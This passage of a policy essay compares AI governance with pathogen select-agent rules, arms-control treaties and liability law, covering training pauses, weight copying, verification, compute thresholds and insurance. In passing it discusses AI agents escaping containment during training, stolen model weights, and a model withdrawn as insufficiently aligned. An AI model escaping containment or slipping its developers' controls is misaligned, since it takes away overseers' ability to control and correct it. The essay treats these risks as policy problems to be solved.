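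Tests halfway through a training run might show that the model is much better at hacking than anyone expected. The July 2026 policy on gain-of-function research requires a scientist who gets a comparably unexpected result to stop and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. The same rule could apply to AI with few changes. OpenAI's internal deadlines are shorter. Staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a serious security violation is false. A training run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

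If an AI agent escapes containment and reaches an outside website, the developer should report it immediately, even if the agent does no damage, because a laboratory would have to report the equivalent. The developer may have better evidence than a laboratory would, since OpenAI's guidelines call for tamper-proof records of what agents do, while laboratories often have to reconstruct an exposure from memory.

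After training, the company copies the weights to a second data centre and onto many chips. Approving each copy, as the select agent programme approves each shipment, would be pointless because nobody can run a large model without copying it. The regulator could instead approve destinations and require a separate review before the company publishes the weights.

A university that leaves the select agent programme has to prove that it has destroyed or transferred its stock. When an AI company retires a model, it can delete every copy it knows of, but it can't prove that no former employee kept one. Strictly speaking, the university can't prove that about its bacteria either, but a hidden culture normally needs a freezer, whereas a model can be kept on a disk.

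### Treaties borrowed from arms control

A national licence does not bind developers abroad, so some researchers have looked to security treaties. Wasil and colleagues studied five agreements or groups of agreements on technologies with both peaceful and military uses.

| Agreement | Power to check | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Inspects nuclear sites and reports to the UN Security Council | Iran worked on a secret programme until an opposition group exposed it in 2002 |
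| START treaties on US and Russian nuclear weapons | Inspections, satellites and exchanges of data | Russia halted inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023 |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | Routine visits, and short-notice inspections that members may not refuse | Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining |
| Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and dual-use goods | None; members agree on lists of goods to control | Russia blocked updates to the lists |
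| Biological Weapons Convention | None | The Soviet Union ran a secret programme |

Wasil and colleagues conclude that an AI agreement will probably need robust verification, but their cases support a slightly weaker claim. Verification seems most useful for confirming a suspicion, provided that the parties still want the agreement. The IAEA had inspectors, but Iranian exiles revealed Iran's secret programme, and the inspectors then found Iran in breach. START inspections lasted only as long as Russia cooperated.

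The study has other lessons for treaty designers. Bodies that decide by consensus can deadlock, as the Wassenaar Arrangement did over Russia. Inspectors often have to refer violations to the UN Security Council, where a single permanent member can veto a response. Some agreements attract members by sharing benefits, such as help with peaceful nuclear energy, so an AI treaty might offer access to safe AI applications.

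*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of the treaty designs substitute advanced chips for uranium. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" would have members regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI, and restrict supplies to states that don't join. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose an "NPT+", modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that would limit the spread of advanced AI, set norms for its use, and share its benefits. They also revive the American idea from the 1940s of putting the dangerous work under international control.

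Countries might cheat on an AI agreement, as the Soviet Union did on the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Baker, one of the researchers Hatz reviews, thinks the problem is manageable if inspectors concentrate on hardware, because few companies make the most advanced chips. Wasil and colleagues mention chips that would alert an international authority if they detected unauthorised code. But chips are harder to find than uranium because they give off no radiation. Controls on training also don't help much once someone has released the trained weights, a problem with no direct nuclear parallel. Inspectors might therefore catch a large secret training run, but they would probably miss someone using a stolen model.

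The politics may be harder than the technology. According to Boudreaux, the Soviet Union rejected international control of nuclear technology in the 1940s because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. Amodei's package includes blocks on chip exports to China, which may make strict rules more acceptable in Washington but could make a treaty with Beijing harder to reach.

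### Files, mixed abilities and ageing thresholds

Model weights are easy to copy. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fits in a file of about one terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can send in a little over two hours. For published models, this ease of copying is close to a decisive objection to a select agent regime. Developers can make unpublished models much harder to steal. If a developer limited outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to one megabit per second, stealing the same file would take about three months. The thief would also need expensive hardware to run the model well. Pathogen inventories have a similar weakness, and regulators respond by controlling who can get near the cultures.

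The objection that dangerous and useful abilities sit in the same system is harder to answer. A microbiologist can often switch to a weakened strain of plague, but a model that finds security holes for defenders can find them for attackers too. A company can offer the public a filtered version and reserve the full one for vetted users. Hickey, in another of the works Hatz reviews, argues for technical differences that would let inspectors tell permitted systems from restricted ones. Both ideas help with deployment, but the full model would still need to be isolated during training, when its developers are still finding out what it can do.

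Thresholds also go out of date quickly. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10^26 calculations today would take about 6 × 10^24 in four years, far below the American thresholds. Legal lists of pathogens go out of date too, as the accidental omission of ricin from the criminal statute showed. A regulator could revise an AI threshold more often than Congress revises a statute, but would need something reliable to measure.

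Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants developers to show adequate safeguards before their models cross agreed thresholds. The company would base these thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. It argues that common standards would let developers be cautious without falling behind rivals.

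Perplexity has serious drawbacks for this purpose. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that scores from different laboratories are hard to compare and that they miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published scores, which come from its internal code. A regulator would therefore need its own tests.

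An industry body might write the standards. thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form one by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Its standards could guide AI companies as the CDC/NIH manual guides laboratories, but the companies would be setting their own rules.

### A dozen rich companies

The select agent programme regulates 230 entities, many of them universities and public laboratories. Only about a dozen companies have published frontier safety frameworks, and the largest are far richer than any university. Supervising so few companies is easier. The programme's 196 inspections in 2024 would be enough to visit each of a dozen developers more than once a month. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further and stations inspectors at nuclear power plants, much as Amodei would place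 evaluators inside AI companies.

A large AI company's wealth makes it harder to supervise, though, because it can hire away a regulator's experts, lobby over every definition and treat a million-dollar fine as a minor expense. The power to stop a training run would deter it more. Officials might hesitate to shut down a service with millions of users, but they could halt the training of the next model without interrupting that service. Hatz also cites proposals for a mixed system, in which private auditors check management and security while a public body runs the most safety-critical tests itself. This would reserve scarce experts for the work where a company's influence over its auditor could do the most damage.

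Compliance costs might also drive work elsewhere. President Trump has argued for lighter rules because of the risk that China will catch up. OpenAI's tighter controls in August give a rough idea of the burden. Help Net Security reports that monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, and that higher security standards significantly delayed research. This burden is real, but far smaller than the apparent rise in the cost of anthrax research after 2002.

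Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that regulated markets attract investment. He points out that environmental standards did not destroy the car industry. But much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, and carmakers had years to adapt, so the parallel is weak for AI, where a few months matter.

Amodei proposes slowing the competitor as well. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he backs three bills to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If the bills preserved the American lead, American companies would have more room to be cautious.

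Lawmakers can also apply the duties to any company that sells in their market, as New York does. A company that wanted American customers would then gain little by training abroad. But it could still train a model overseas and use it only there, and the 2026 break-ins showed that a model can do harm before anyone sells it.

### Liability or product rules instead?

Some critics think comparing AI with dangerous materials is misleading. As Hatz summarises their case, nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI is a general-purpose technology that private companies develop and the whole economy uses. Select agents are an even narrower category, so the criticism applies at least as strongly to comparing AI with them. On this view, lawmakers should regulate AI as a product, as the European Union's AI Act partly does, or make developers pay for the harm they cause.

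Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ, because it can supply concepts, show which approaches failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a sound reason to study the select agent rules, but it doesn't show that any particular rule would work for AI.

Liability has an advantage over licensing because no official has to choose a threshold. The developer, who knows most about the model, decides which precautions are worth taking and pays if it gets them wrong. As with laboratories, though, a victim has to prove where the harm came from, and a catastrophe can cost more than the company owns. Detailed records of what an AI agent did would make the source of harm easier to prove than it was in the Birmingham smallpox case.

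Nuclear law deals with the second problem by making the plant's operator liable, often up to a limit, and requiring insurance or a government guarantee. Trout has examined this as a model for AI. A liability limit weakens the deterrent, though an insurer would have its own reasons to check the company's precautions before covering it.

Product rules mainly apply once a company puts a model on the market, which is too late if the model escapes during training. Neither approach rules out a licence. Under Amodei's outline, a company that followed every safety rule would still have to pay for damage caused by its carelessness. Similarly, a select agent certificate generally doesn't protect a university from a negligence suit.
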